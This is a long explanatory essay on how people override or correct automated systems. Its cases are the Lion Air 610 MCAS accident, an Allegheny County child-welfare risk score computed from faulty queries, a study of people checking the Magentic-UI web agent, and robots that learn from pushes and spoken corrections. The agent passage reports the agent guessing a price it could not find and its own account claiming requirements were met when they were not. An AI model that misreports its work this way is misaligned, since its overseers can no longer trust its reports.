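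The airline had missed an earlier chance to find the fault. At training meetings in February 2020, staff discussed how different markets use passengers' titles, but nobody mentioned the link between titles and weights. The tests before the upgrade didn't cover it either. People familiar with British usage could have told the programmers that "Miss" was ambiguous, but they had no reason to unless they knew that the system used titles to work out weights.

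After the incident, someone checked the titles every day, and the operations department compared the load sheets with the booked passenger loads. That comparison could reveal an unlikely number of children even if the cause was a fault nobody had thought of. The AAIB reports a later upgrade to the load-sheet system but doesn't describe how it changed the rule.

### A replacement sensor with a constant error

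Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta for Pangkal Pinang on the morning of 29 October 2018 and crashed into the sea about eleven minutes later. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, published its findings in the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

The aircraft was a Boeing 737-8 MAX with an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose. Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. From the take-off run until the recording ended, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right.

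Engineers had fitted the left sensor the day before to fix a different fault. The old sensor failed intermittently, and when it did, the computers detected that its data was invalid and the captain's display showed warning flags in place of his speed and altitude. The replacement, a repaired unit from another aircraft, gave readings that were wrong by a constant amount but looked normal, and the computers accepted them as valid.

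The installation test should have revealed the error. The engineer didn't have the equipment for the recommended method, and he didn't record the readings from the alternative. He later gave investigators photographs that he said showed the test, but KNKT established that they were of a different aircraft.

### How MCAS used the reading

The false reading went to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which Boeing had added to the 737 MAX to improve its handling at high angles of attack. If the angle of attack exceeded a threshold while a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It used only one of the two sensors on each flight.

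A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. MCAS then reset, and if the reading was still too high after five seconds, it pushed the nose down again. Boeing's engineers had assumed pilots would use the switches to bring the aircraft fully back into balance each time.

This makes sense with an accurate sensor, because the angle falls when the nose comes down, and MCAS then returns the stabiliser to its original position. On flight 610, the left sensor's reading stayed high even when the nose was low. At one point early in the flight, while the aircraft was descending, the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right read minus 3.

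On earlier 737s, a pilot could stop any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser by pulling back on the control column. Boeing also disabled this simpler override whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling up.

### Twenty-six activations

The pilots first retracted the flaps about two minutes after take-off. The stabiliser then moved nose-down for about ten seconds, and the pilots extended the flaps again. They retracted them a second time at 23:25:27 UTC, about six and a half minutes before the flight ended. KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 manual nose-up inputs in those minutes. MCAS therefore activated about once every 15 seconds.

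In a typical sequence, MCAS started to push the nose down at 23:26:00. Six seconds later, the captain interrupted it and trimmed the nose up for six seconds. MCAS activated again at 23:26:17, five seconds after he stopped. He trimmed the nose up again for four seconds, and five seconds later MCAS activated once more.

Pilots read the stabiliser's position on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down and zero is the limit. The setting before take-off was 6.6. For most of the flight, the captain's corrections brought it back above 5, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet. His overrides worked, but he had to keep making them while speaking to controllers and trying to find out what was wrong.

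At 23:30:48, the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's chronology lists no warning about the stabiliser before the first officer replied "I have control". In the final minute, the first officer's corrections were much shorter than the captain's. The table gives the last stabiliser position KNKT reports for each exchange.

| Time (UTC) | Automatic nose-down | Manual nose-up | Stabiliser position | Force on the first officer's column |
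|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.5 | not given |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 3.4 | 65 lb |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 23:31:53 | until the recording ended | none | not given | not given |

The first four MCAS activations lasted 23 seconds in total, while the pilots' corrections lasted 10 seconds. When the flaps are up, MCAS also moves the stabiliser faster than the pilots' switches do. The 8-second activation at 23:31:00 moved the stabiliser from 5.4 to 3.4 units, and a 4-second correction soon afterwards recovered half a unit. By the end, the first officer was pulling with 93 pounds (42 kg) of force, above the 75-pound maximum that the certification standard allows for a short two-handed pull.

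### The same aircraft the evening before

A different crew had flown the aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta the previous evening, with the same sensor and the same error. Just after take-off, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started and continued for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. The captain gave control to the first officer, then compared the displays with a standby instrument and found that his own display was wrong.

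An off-duty pilot in the cockpit then noticed that the aircraft was descending, and the first officer found the control column too heavy to hold. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain decided that the fault was a runaway stabiliser, for which pilots already had a checklist. He used two switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor.

When he reconnected the motor a few minutes later, the nose-down movements began again almost immediately, because disconnecting it had not corrected the reading that caused them. He disconnected the motor again, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser with a hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

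This override lasted because it disabled everything that could move the stabiliser electrically, including the pilots' own switches. But disconnecting the motor does not guarantee recovery. In March 2019, a false angle-of-attack reading activated the same function on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, and the crew also disconnected the motor. According to the preliminary findings that KNKT summarises, they then found that manual trim was not working, and the aircraft crashed.

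### What the next crew could have known

After landing in Jakarta, the captain described the problems to an engineer, entered some of them in the aircraft's technical log and filed a report with the airline's safety department.

| What had happened | In the technical log | In the safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and altitude displays disagreed | yes | yes |
| A warning light for the control column's artificial resistance came on | yes | no |
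| Automatic trim ran in the wrong direction | no | yes |
| The stick shaker ran for the whole flight | no | no |
| The captain disconnected the stabiliser motor | no | no |

The safety report contained the best clue for the next crew, but the department did not acknowledge it until about 8:30 a.m., two hours after flight 610 crashed. Somebody had returned the switches to their normal position after landing, which removed the only physical sign that the crew had used them. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of the logged problems before flight 610 left.

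The stick shaker and the disagreement between the speed displays both resulted from the angle-of-attack reading. The captain thought the disagreement had caused the stick shaker, so he left the stick shaker out of his report. Users who report only what they think is the cause can omit the evidence needed to correct their mistake.

Working from the log, the engineer in Jakarta cleaned an electrical connector and the pressure lines used to measure speed and altitude. His tests found nothing wrong, and he released the aircraft at 2:30 in the morning. He omitted a required leak test, but even the complete procedures for speed and altitude disagreements could not have found this fault, because they did not include measuring the sensor's angle.

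A fuller log entry might still have changed the outcome. If the next pilots had read that the automatic trim kept pushing the nose down until the crew disconnected the motor, they would have learned of an override that worked on this aircraft, but not why it was necessary.

### Symptoms without a cause

The computers used the angle of attack to correct the captain's speed and altitude, so one false reading appeared to the pilots as several separate faults. They saw two disagreement messages and a warning light, and felt the control column shaking. The angle itself did not appear on any display because Lion Air had not chosen Boeing's optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20% of airlines had.

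The aircraft was also supposed to display AOA DISAGREE whenever the two sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. The readings on Flight 610 easily met that condition, but the software supplied to Boeing showed the message only on aircraft with the optional indicator. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020.

The message might not have helped the pilots control the aircraft, because its checklist didn't tell them to do anything. It would probably have been more useful to the maintenance engineer, who could replace the sensor. KNKT believes that the evening crew would most likely have logged it, and the procedure for that message would then have led the engineer to check the sensor's values.

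Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS, the function that used the reading. The pilots could see the trim wheels turn and feel the column grow heavier, but nothing in the cockpit connected these signs with an angle-of-attack sensor. On flight 610, the captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist. The first officer took time to find it and was still working through it while MCAS kept activating. The false reading had made the airspeed display unreliable, but it had also caused a runaway stabiliser, which the checklist didn't address and the crew didn't recognise.

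In simulator sessions in 2012, Boeing tested how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate a cause, so the test pilots had no stick shaker and no conflicting speeds or altitudes to deal with. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise the movement quickly and correct it. In 2016, it raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, and reassessed the hazard without changing its classification. The new limit applied to each activation, so two full activations without a correction would have taken the stabiliser from 5 units to 0 on the pilots' scale, where one unit equals one degree. KNKT considered the design and certification of MCAS inadequate.

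### The redesign

In a statement on KNKT's final report, Boeing said that MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed, and only once in response to an erroneous reading, and that pilots would always be able to overcome its effect with the control column. The company promised new manuals and training, and claimed that the software changes would prevent the flight control conditions of this accident from ever recurring. Regulators had not yet certified the software changes.

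Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong. The warehouse robot with two weights for one crate had the same problem, but it still had to move the crate, whereas MCAS can stay off when its inputs conflict. On flight 610, the 21-degree difference would have been a clear reason for it not to activate. The comparison would miss an error that affected both sensors equally, so the limit on repetition matters more in that case. After one false activation, the pilots could correct the stabiliser without having to do it again five seconds later.

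Even then, a sensor with a constant error of 21 degrees would keep the stick shaker running and make the captain's speed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's. Boeing also told KNKT that it would make the AOA DISAGREE message work on every 737 MAX before the fleet returned to service. A crew with this fault could then record the message in the log, and an engineer would have a reason to check the sensor instead of cleaning the pressure lines.

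## Child-welfare screening: overriding a score computed from wrong data

Staff on a child-welfare hotline can open the records a computer uses to calculate a family's risk score. They also have more time than the pilots of flight 610, who had minutes to act and could not look up the reading that made the system keep pushing the nose down. In 2016, such a score was launched in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, and a fault later caused some scores to be calculated from wrong inputs. The screen did not show which scores were wrong, but researchers later recalculated them and compared both versions with the staff's decisions.

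### What a call worker decides

A call worker takes reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate reports that allege abuse, but she decides whether it investigates the rest, which mostly allege neglect. If she "screens in" a report, an investigator visits the home. In about 9% of these discretionary investigations, a child leaves home for foster care within three months.

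Until 2016, Allegheny County staff searched the county's records by hand. According to an older version of the county Department of Human Services' document *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an analysis found that they were screening out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screening in 48% of the lowest-risk ones. The county therefore introduced the tool in August 2016.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the first version of the screening tool. One statistical model estimated each child's chance of being removed from the home, and another estimated the chance of a further report to the hotline. The inputs covered everyone named in the report and included demographic details, earlier contact with child welfare, use of public benefits, criminal justice records and behavioural health records. The tool converted each estimate to a score from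 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest score across all the children and both models, without the inputs.

If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". The worker could still close the report with a supervisor's approval, and she needed no approval to investigate a family with a low score.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes later versions of the tool, in which the score predicts court-ordered removal within two years. For the riskiest reports that involve a child aged 16 or under, the worker now sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice without a number, and a supervisor must still approve any decision not to investigate.

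### Zeros where there should have been a history

The fault was that some of the queries that fetched a family's data when a call came in wrongly returned zero, so a family with a history could appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the inputs and reran the model. Some recalculated values differed from the originals for other reasons, such as a change in whom the county listed as the alleged perpetrator, but the researchers thought these differences were unlikely to matter as much.

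The analysis covered reports from January 2015 to December 2017, about a year and a half on each side of the launch. It excluded reports without a score, reports the county was legally required to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation. This left 11,802 reports with 27,575 records, one for each child in a report.

The displayed score was usually equal to or very close to the correct one, though in some cases the removal score was more than 12 points too low. The correct score is the one the model would have produced from the right inputs, and it can still be a bad prediction.

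| Reports after the launch | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Reports labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 displayed, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 displayed, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |

Staff therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, compared with 34% of all mandatory labels. Because the 34% includes the mistaken labels, the rate for correct labels must have been slightly lower. Staff were better at compensating for scores that were too low. When the correct score called for a mandatory label, they investigated about equally often whatever score they saw. For scores that were too high, De-Arteaga and colleagues found a clear difference only in the top band.

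Staff investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after the tool's launch. Among reports whose correct score called for a mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%, so they hadn't simply ignored the tool.

The result is less reassuring for the families, since 57% of those with a mistaken label were still investigated. Some would have been investigated anyway, because the call itself was worrying or their correct score was just below 18. The researchers couldn't reproduce the fault for earlier years, so there is no comparable group from before the launch to show how many investigations the label caused.

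### Rejecting a score without finding the fault

The fault didn't affect what call workers had heard on the call, or the county's data system, where they could still look up the family's correct history. They had also learned to read those records before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this helped, and ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well. By 2026, no one who had joined the hotline in the previous ten years had worked there without the tool.

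Because workers have these other sources, an override doesn't prove that anyone noticed an error. A worker who reads about four earlier reports and decides to investigate will make the right decision about a family whose score is wrongly low, even if she never wonders why it is low. The study shows that staff kept using their own judgement and that this protected some families, but not how often they recognised a score as wrong.

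Their judgement seems to have been sound. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case or provided services for more than half of those whose score was too low, but for only 15% of the others. Investigators don't see the score, so they weren't following it.

Whatever the worker noticed, she couldn't correct the input. The data system had the family's four earlier reports recorded correctly, so she had nothing to fix there, but the query had misread them as 0. If the tool had let her replace the 0 with a 4, she would have corrected only that family's score, much as TUI's staff corrected one booking at a time. Preventing the same error for other families required changing the query. Until somebody found the fault, it kept affecting scores, including those of families whose calls were too vague for a worker to form her own view.

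### What a log of overrides could have revealed

The number of overrides would have been a weak signal of such a fault. If 100 of 1,000 mandatory labels were mistaken, then at the rates in the study, staff would override 340 labels, 43 of them mistaken. An overridden label would therefore have about a 13% chance of being wrong (43/340), compared with 10% for any label. The difference is small because staff also override many correct labels, for reasons such as a recent investigation of the same family.

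Scores that were too low could leave a child in danger, yet these errors would have left even less trace than scores that were too high. A supervisor had to approve a decision to close a report with a mandatory label, so a second person learned of every such disagreement. A worker who investigated a family despite a low score didn't need approval, and her decision would look like any other to a later reader.

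A log of overrides would have been much more useful if it included workers' reasons. If workers could mark "family has a history that the score seems to miss", thirty such marks in a month would give an engineer grounds to compare the query's results with the records. The log would also need to save the inputs used for each score, because the county's data changes as cases develop.

Engineers could have caught this fault without any overrides by regularly comparing a sample of inputs with the records, or by checking whether zeros had become more common than in the data used to build the model. But reports from staff can also reveal faults that nobody has thought to test for.

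Staff may not report wrong scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to study how they treated such scores. They paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and didn't account for context. Both complaints may be fair, but people who can always explain away a strange score have little reason to report it. In Allegheny, the fault often left the past out of the score, which is the opposite of what these caseworkers complained about.

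### People who check an agent's work

Other research gives less reason to rely on people to catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that browses the web to answer questions and displays a record of its steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

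In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of twelve attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people affected noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the answer's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. The questions differed between the summaries, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

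For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display, with links to the evidence for each item. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the original one, and two answers in each set were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Original display | New display |
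|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants recognised no more errors with the new display than with the original. Their accuracy was slightly higher with it only because they rejected two correct answers with the original. They found errors faster with the new display, but were more confident when they missed one. With so few participants, these differences are rough estimates, and even the increase in misplaced confidence could be close to zero.

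That increase may have occurred because the new display repeated the agent's errors. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand, but they followed the agent's own account of what it had done. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick next to it.

An explanation of the Allegheny score could have had the same weakness. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the tool's inputs might have helped staff spot the fault, but might also have led them to trust the tidy list and stop reading the records. A worker who saw "Earlier reports: 0" would notice the error only if she knew the real number or looked it up. Showing each input next to its source record would make that comparison easier, provided the display retrieved the record without using the faulty query.

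The hotline staff were better placed than participants in the agent study. They were trained for the decision and heard the caller themselves, whereas the participants had about five minutes to judge somebody else's finished work. But the agent study's disappointing result is consistent with a review of 106 experiments, cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. Either following bad advice or rejecting good advice can cause such a result, so the review is evidence of poor reliance in general, not only of excessive trust.

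### The tool in 2025 and 2026

The county's current version of *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* states that the tool is in use and supports professional judgement without replacing it. Critics mostly object to what goes into the score and what it predicts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports the concern that the tool may direct more scrutiny at poor families, because appearing in the records of public programmes is a sign of poverty. *AI Mismatches* (2025) points out that the tool uses foster care as a stand-in for long-term maltreatment, while welfare workers must judge whether a child is safe now.

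In January 2023, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining the tool over possible discrimination against families with disabilities (Fortune, 2023). The inquiry had still produced no public findings by July 2026, according to *The Number That Knocks*, a newsletter article hostile to such tools (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026).

The county disputed the Associated Press's reporting on racial disparities in 2022 and has long pointed out that staff can override the score. Its director of human services, Erin Dalton, argued in an article carried by NCJA, a criminal justice association, that workers shouldn't have to make about 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

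The best recent evidence for the county's side comes from Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom disclose that they built the tool under contract. Before the tool launched, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a White child. The researchers estimate that the tool narrowed this gap by 3.3 points and roughly halved the gap in removals within three months. The fault doesn't affect these results because the researchers used recalculated scores from a later version.

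Most of the improvement came from high-risk reports, where an investigation is the default and a supervisor has to approve an override. This complicates the case for making overrides easier. The default probably made staff decisions more consistent, but it also made it harder to spare a family an investigation when a faulty query had produced its high score. The county doesn't share the score beyond call screening, so a parent in that position would have no chance to point out the mistake.

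## Robots: whether a correction changes one movement or all later ones

A call worker in Allegheny County who rejected a family's score did not change the tool, but a robot's designers can make an intervention also change what the robot does later. Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee over a laptop and a person pushes the arm aside. When she lets go, the arm could return to its old path, avoid the laptop for the rest of this movement, or avoid laptops from then on. The same push can therefore be a one-off override or a persistent edit, and she may not know which.

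### A disturbance or a message

Robots that work close to people usually have impedance control, which makes an arm behave as if a spring joined it to its planned path. A person can safely push the arm away, but it returns when she lets go. The designers have in effect treated her push as a disturbance to absorb, which is right if she bumped the arm by accident. But if she pushed it on purpose, to keep the cup it is carrying away from a laptop, she has to keep pushing until the cup has passed the laptop, and push again on the next trip.

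Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argue that people often push a robot on purpose because it is doing something wrong. The robot arm has already chosen the best path for its objective, so if someone still needs to intervene, the objective is probably wrong. In their method, the robot therefore uses the push as evidence about what the person wants and replans the rest of the movement to match.

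As a middle course, the robot can bend its current path in the direction of the push but keep its objective. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, simulated this method and one that changes the objective, with a laptop in the robot's way. The robot that changed its objective avoided the laptop unaided after four corrections, while the one that only bent its path needed more. If a person pushes the robot away from one obstacle, a changed objective can also make it leave more room around the next one.

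### From a push to new weights

Bajcsy and colleagues describe the objective as a reward that the robot maximises. It is easier to follow here as a cost to minimise, which reverses the signs:

C(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

Here ξ is the robot's path, its positions over time. Each Φ is a feature, a number that measures one aspect of the whole path, such as how close it comes to the laptop. Each θ is a weight that sets how much the corresponding feature adds to the cost C. The designers choose the features, and the robot learns the weights from people's pushes.

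When somebody pushes the arm, the robot first estimates the path she would prefer:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H

The planned path is ξ_R and the corrected one is ξ_H. U_H records the push at the moment it happens and is zero at all other times. The matrix A links neighbouring points, so that a push at one point bends the path smoothly around it, and μ sets how far the path bends. The robot then compares the features of the two paths and updates its weights:

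θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(ξ_R) − Φ(ξ_H))

The number α sets the step size. If the corrected path has less of a feature than the planned one, the weight on that feature rises, and the robot avoids the feature more.

This rule rests on an assumption about people. They are more likely to indicate a path if it has a low cost by their own standards and stays close to the robot's path. After a single push, the robot looks for the weights θ that maximise

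θ · (Φ(ξ_R) − Φ(ξ_H)) − |θ − θ_old|² / 2α

The first part of the objective measures how much better the corrected path scores than the planned one, and the second penalizes moving far from the old weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule. The robot keeps only its single best estimate of the weights, because an exact method would keep a probability for every possible set and be too slow for a moving arm.

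Suppose the cost of a path is its length plus two features whose weights the robot can learn. All three measures run from 0 to 1, and α is 1. The person pushes the arm away from the laptop and accidentally lifts the arm a little.

| Feature | Planned path | Corrected path | Planned minus corrected | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the laptop | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
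| Height above the desk | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The robot then replans. A pile of books stands beside the laptop, which gives it three routes to choose from.

| Route | Length | Closeness to the laptop | Height | Cost with old weights | Cost with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the laptop | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Low, around the laptop and the books | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
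| High, around the laptop and over the books | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The arm now avoids the laptop, as she intended, but it also carries her coffee high over the books. Her accidental lift halved the weight on height, and without that change the robot would have taken the low route. In practice, the robot makes a smaller update at every moment while she pushes.

### Ten people and a robot arm

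Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. The seven-joint arm held a cup, which it tilted in one task, carried too high in another, and moved over a laptop in a third. The researchers showed participants the path they wanted and asked them to correct the arm with as little pushing as possible. Everyone did each task twice with the learning method and twice with impedance control.

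When the arm learned, participants used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm stayed closer to the desired behaviour. Participants also rated both versions from 1 to 7, with higher scores being better.

| Survey scale or question | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| It took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 |
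| It worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| I could easily anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The last difference was not significant. One participant said that after a hard push the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. Participants were editing the robot's weights without seeing them, so they could only infer from its movements what they had changed.

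The tasks were also easy to interpret, because in each one a push could teach the robot only about the weight that was wrong. The study measured only the movement in progress, which took about 15 seconds. Bajcsy and colleagues leave open when a robot should apply what it has learned to a new task.

### When one push changes two things

Losey and colleagues call changes like the one to the coffee's height unintended learning. To prevent it, they have the robot assume that the person means to change only one feature at a time, so it updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, closeness to the laptop changed by 0.5 and height by only 0.2, so the weight on height would stay at 0.4. The low route would then have a total penalty of 0.87 and the high one 0.89, so the arm would keep the coffee low. If she also wanted to change the height, she could push the arm again.

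They first compared the two rules in a simulation of a person who wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards herself. She had to correct the arm at 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every weight, and at 3.56 when it updated only one.

Twelve people then tried both rules on the real arm. In the first task, the arm carried the cup too high but held it at the right angle. In the second, both the height and the angle were wrong. Updating one weight at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction in both tasks, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. In the second task, the robot also ended up with more accurate weights. In the first, it kept the correct angle better but learned the height less well. The two rules did not differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed.

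The result on height may be worse because the rule can select the wrong feature. If a person lowers the cup a little but accidentally tilts it a lot, the robot updates only the weight on tilt and ignores the intended change. Updating every weight would at least have taught it something about height.

People may also need several pushes to express one wish. The 2017 update treats each push as separate evidence, whereas *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) considers how successive pushes relate to each other.

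Even if the robot identifies the right feature, it may apply the correction too widely. Suppose someone pushes the robot's arm to tilt an empty cup so that it fits under a shelf, and the robot lowers its weight on keeping cups upright. If it keeps that weight for later tasks, it may spill the next full cup, because the push didn't indicate that the correction applied only to empty cups. The designers could add a feature for how full a cup is, but they would have to foresee the need for it.

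### When a correction fits none of the features

A person may also care about something the robot has no feature for. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who pushes an arm down to keep a cup near the table, when the robot has no feature for height. The corrected path may still differ from the planned one in features the robot does have. The update rule will then change the weights on those features, although they have nothing to do with what the person wants.

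Bobu and colleagues therefore have the robot estimate how well any set of weights could explain the push. In their model, the probability of a push is proportional to

e^(−βC)

where C is the cost of the resulting movement under a given set of weights. The number β measures how consistently people choose low-cost pushes. At β = 0 their pushes are random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best one. Earlier methods fixed β in advance, but this robot estimates it along with the weights. If the arm has features only for the laptop and the cup's angle, a downward push is a poor way to improve either. Every set of weights then explains the push badly, and the estimate of β falls. Bobu and colleagues call this estimate the robot's situational confidence.

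The robot can use it to decide how much to learn. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), an earlier paper on this idea, proposes that robots learn cautiously from corrections that seem irrelevant to every objective they can represent. It reports that this reduced unintended learning when people corrected a physical robot arm. The person's push then has little lasting effect. This is better than teaching the robot something false, but it doesn't give her what she wanted. She may have to keep pushing, and she won't know why unless the robot tells her that it can't interpret the correction. She could supply the missing feature by guiding the arm from positions where the feature is strong, such as high above the table, to positions where it is weak.

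Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the check can also fail, because a robot's existing features may account for a push fairly well even when the person meant something else. This becomes more likely as designers add features, since one of them will often happen to fit. The researchers call for more work on how a robot can show people what it has learned.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) also studies corrections, and *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) treats changes to the robot's surroundings as a form of correction.

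### Corrections in words

A user who can speak to a robot can correct it without using force. She can say "keep away from the laptop" without implying anything about the cup's height. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes DROC, a system that stores what it learns from such remarks. DROC uses GPT-4, a large language model, to interpret each correction, decide what to keep and retrieve it when a later task needs it.

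In the paper's main example, a user asks a one-armed robot to put scissors in a closed drawer. It reaches for the scissors first, which would leave it no free hand for the drawer, so she tells it to open the drawer first. DROC classifies this as a correction to the plan and writes a new plan. When the gripper then misses the handle, she says "move a little bit to the right" and "a bit more". These are corrections to a skill, so DROC changes the movement, not the plan. It has to look up the previous correction to interpret "a bit more".

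After each skill or plan, the language model summarises what might be useful again. From a plan, it might store that the robot can hold only one thing at a time, or that the user prefers milk to cola. From a skill, it might store how to grip a handle and how far to pull it. Without this step, a correction could disappear once the conversation grew too long for the model to process.

DROC reuses some kinds of knowledge more widely than others. It can apply what it knows about the robot's physical limits and the user's preferences to any task. For a grip, it first looks for stored tasks with a similar description, then compares images of the objects, because a grip that works on a drawer with a horizontal handle may fail on one with a knob.

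Zha and colleagues tested DROC on five skills, such as opening a drawer and hanging a cup on a rack. They repeated each task three times, moving or replacing the objects between rounds. In the first round, DROC needed about half as many corrections as an earlier system that treated every correction as a new instruction and kept no memory of past ones. After two rounds, DROC needed few or no corrections.

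For plans, they corrected the robot on one task and then counted the corrections it needed on a related one. They compared DROC with a version that saved whole plans instead of extracting the lesson from them.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Corrections with DROC | Corrections with saved plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| User preferences | The user wants stationery in the white drawer | 0.5 | 1 |
| What is feasible | The robot has one hand | 0.67 | 1.33 |
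| Common sense | Clothes of the same type belong together | 0 | 1.5 |
| The surroundings | The white shelf is full | 0.5 | 1.5 |

These averages come from only three trials of each scenario. Three of the researchers gave the corrections for the skills, and they knew what the system could understand, so other people might need to give more corrections.

The stationery example also shows how a system can apply a correction too broadly. The system learned this preference while putting away scissors and later used it when clearing a table. If the user had meant only the scissors, the system would still have put her pens in the white drawer.

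DROC's stored sentences are much easier to read than a set of weights, but Zha and colleagues don't describe a way for users to list or delete them. This could cause trouble when a stored fact goes out of date, as "the white shelf is full" does once somebody takes a book away. DROC updates its stored information about objects after its own actions and after corrections, so it could miss a change that a person makes between tasks. The user would then have to infer from the robot's behaviour that it still treated the shelf as full.

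### Why are you looking in the refrigerator?

When a robot explains the belief behind an action, the user can find an error in that belief directly. *Explainable Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Daruna, Das and Chernova, 2022) gives the example of a user who asks a robot to fetch coffee. The robot goes to the refrigerator, and when she asks why, it answers that food is stored there and coffee is a food. She can then tell it that the coffee is in the pantry.

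The robot stores its facts in a knowledge graph, a network of statements such as "a cup can be filled". To infer facts that nobody has entered, it uses an embedding, which represents every object as a list of numbers and every relation as a calculation on those lists. The embedding gives each possible statement a score, and the robot accepts statements that score high enough. The individual numbers have no meaning of their own, so the robot can't explain an inference by showing the numbers to a user.

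Daruna and colleagues therefore train a second model, a decision tree, to imitate the embedding on statements similar to the one being explained. The tree identifies the chains of facts that support the inference, and a template turns them into English. The tree's agreement with the embedding scored 98.9 out of 100, compared with 87.9 for an earlier method. The explanation is still a reconstruction by another model, and the method relies on both models giving the same answer about the statement.

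To test whether people could correct the robot, the researchers randomly corrupted 30% of its facts, which produced wrong inferences, such as that a sponge is used for microwaving. Eighteen people recruited online then read explanations of wrong inferences. They could keep each supporting fact, choose one of three alternatives or select "None of the above". Three people answered each question, and their majority answer was right 86.6% of the time. One person working alone would probably do worse, since three people answering independently would reach that accuracy by majority vote if each were right about 77% of the time.

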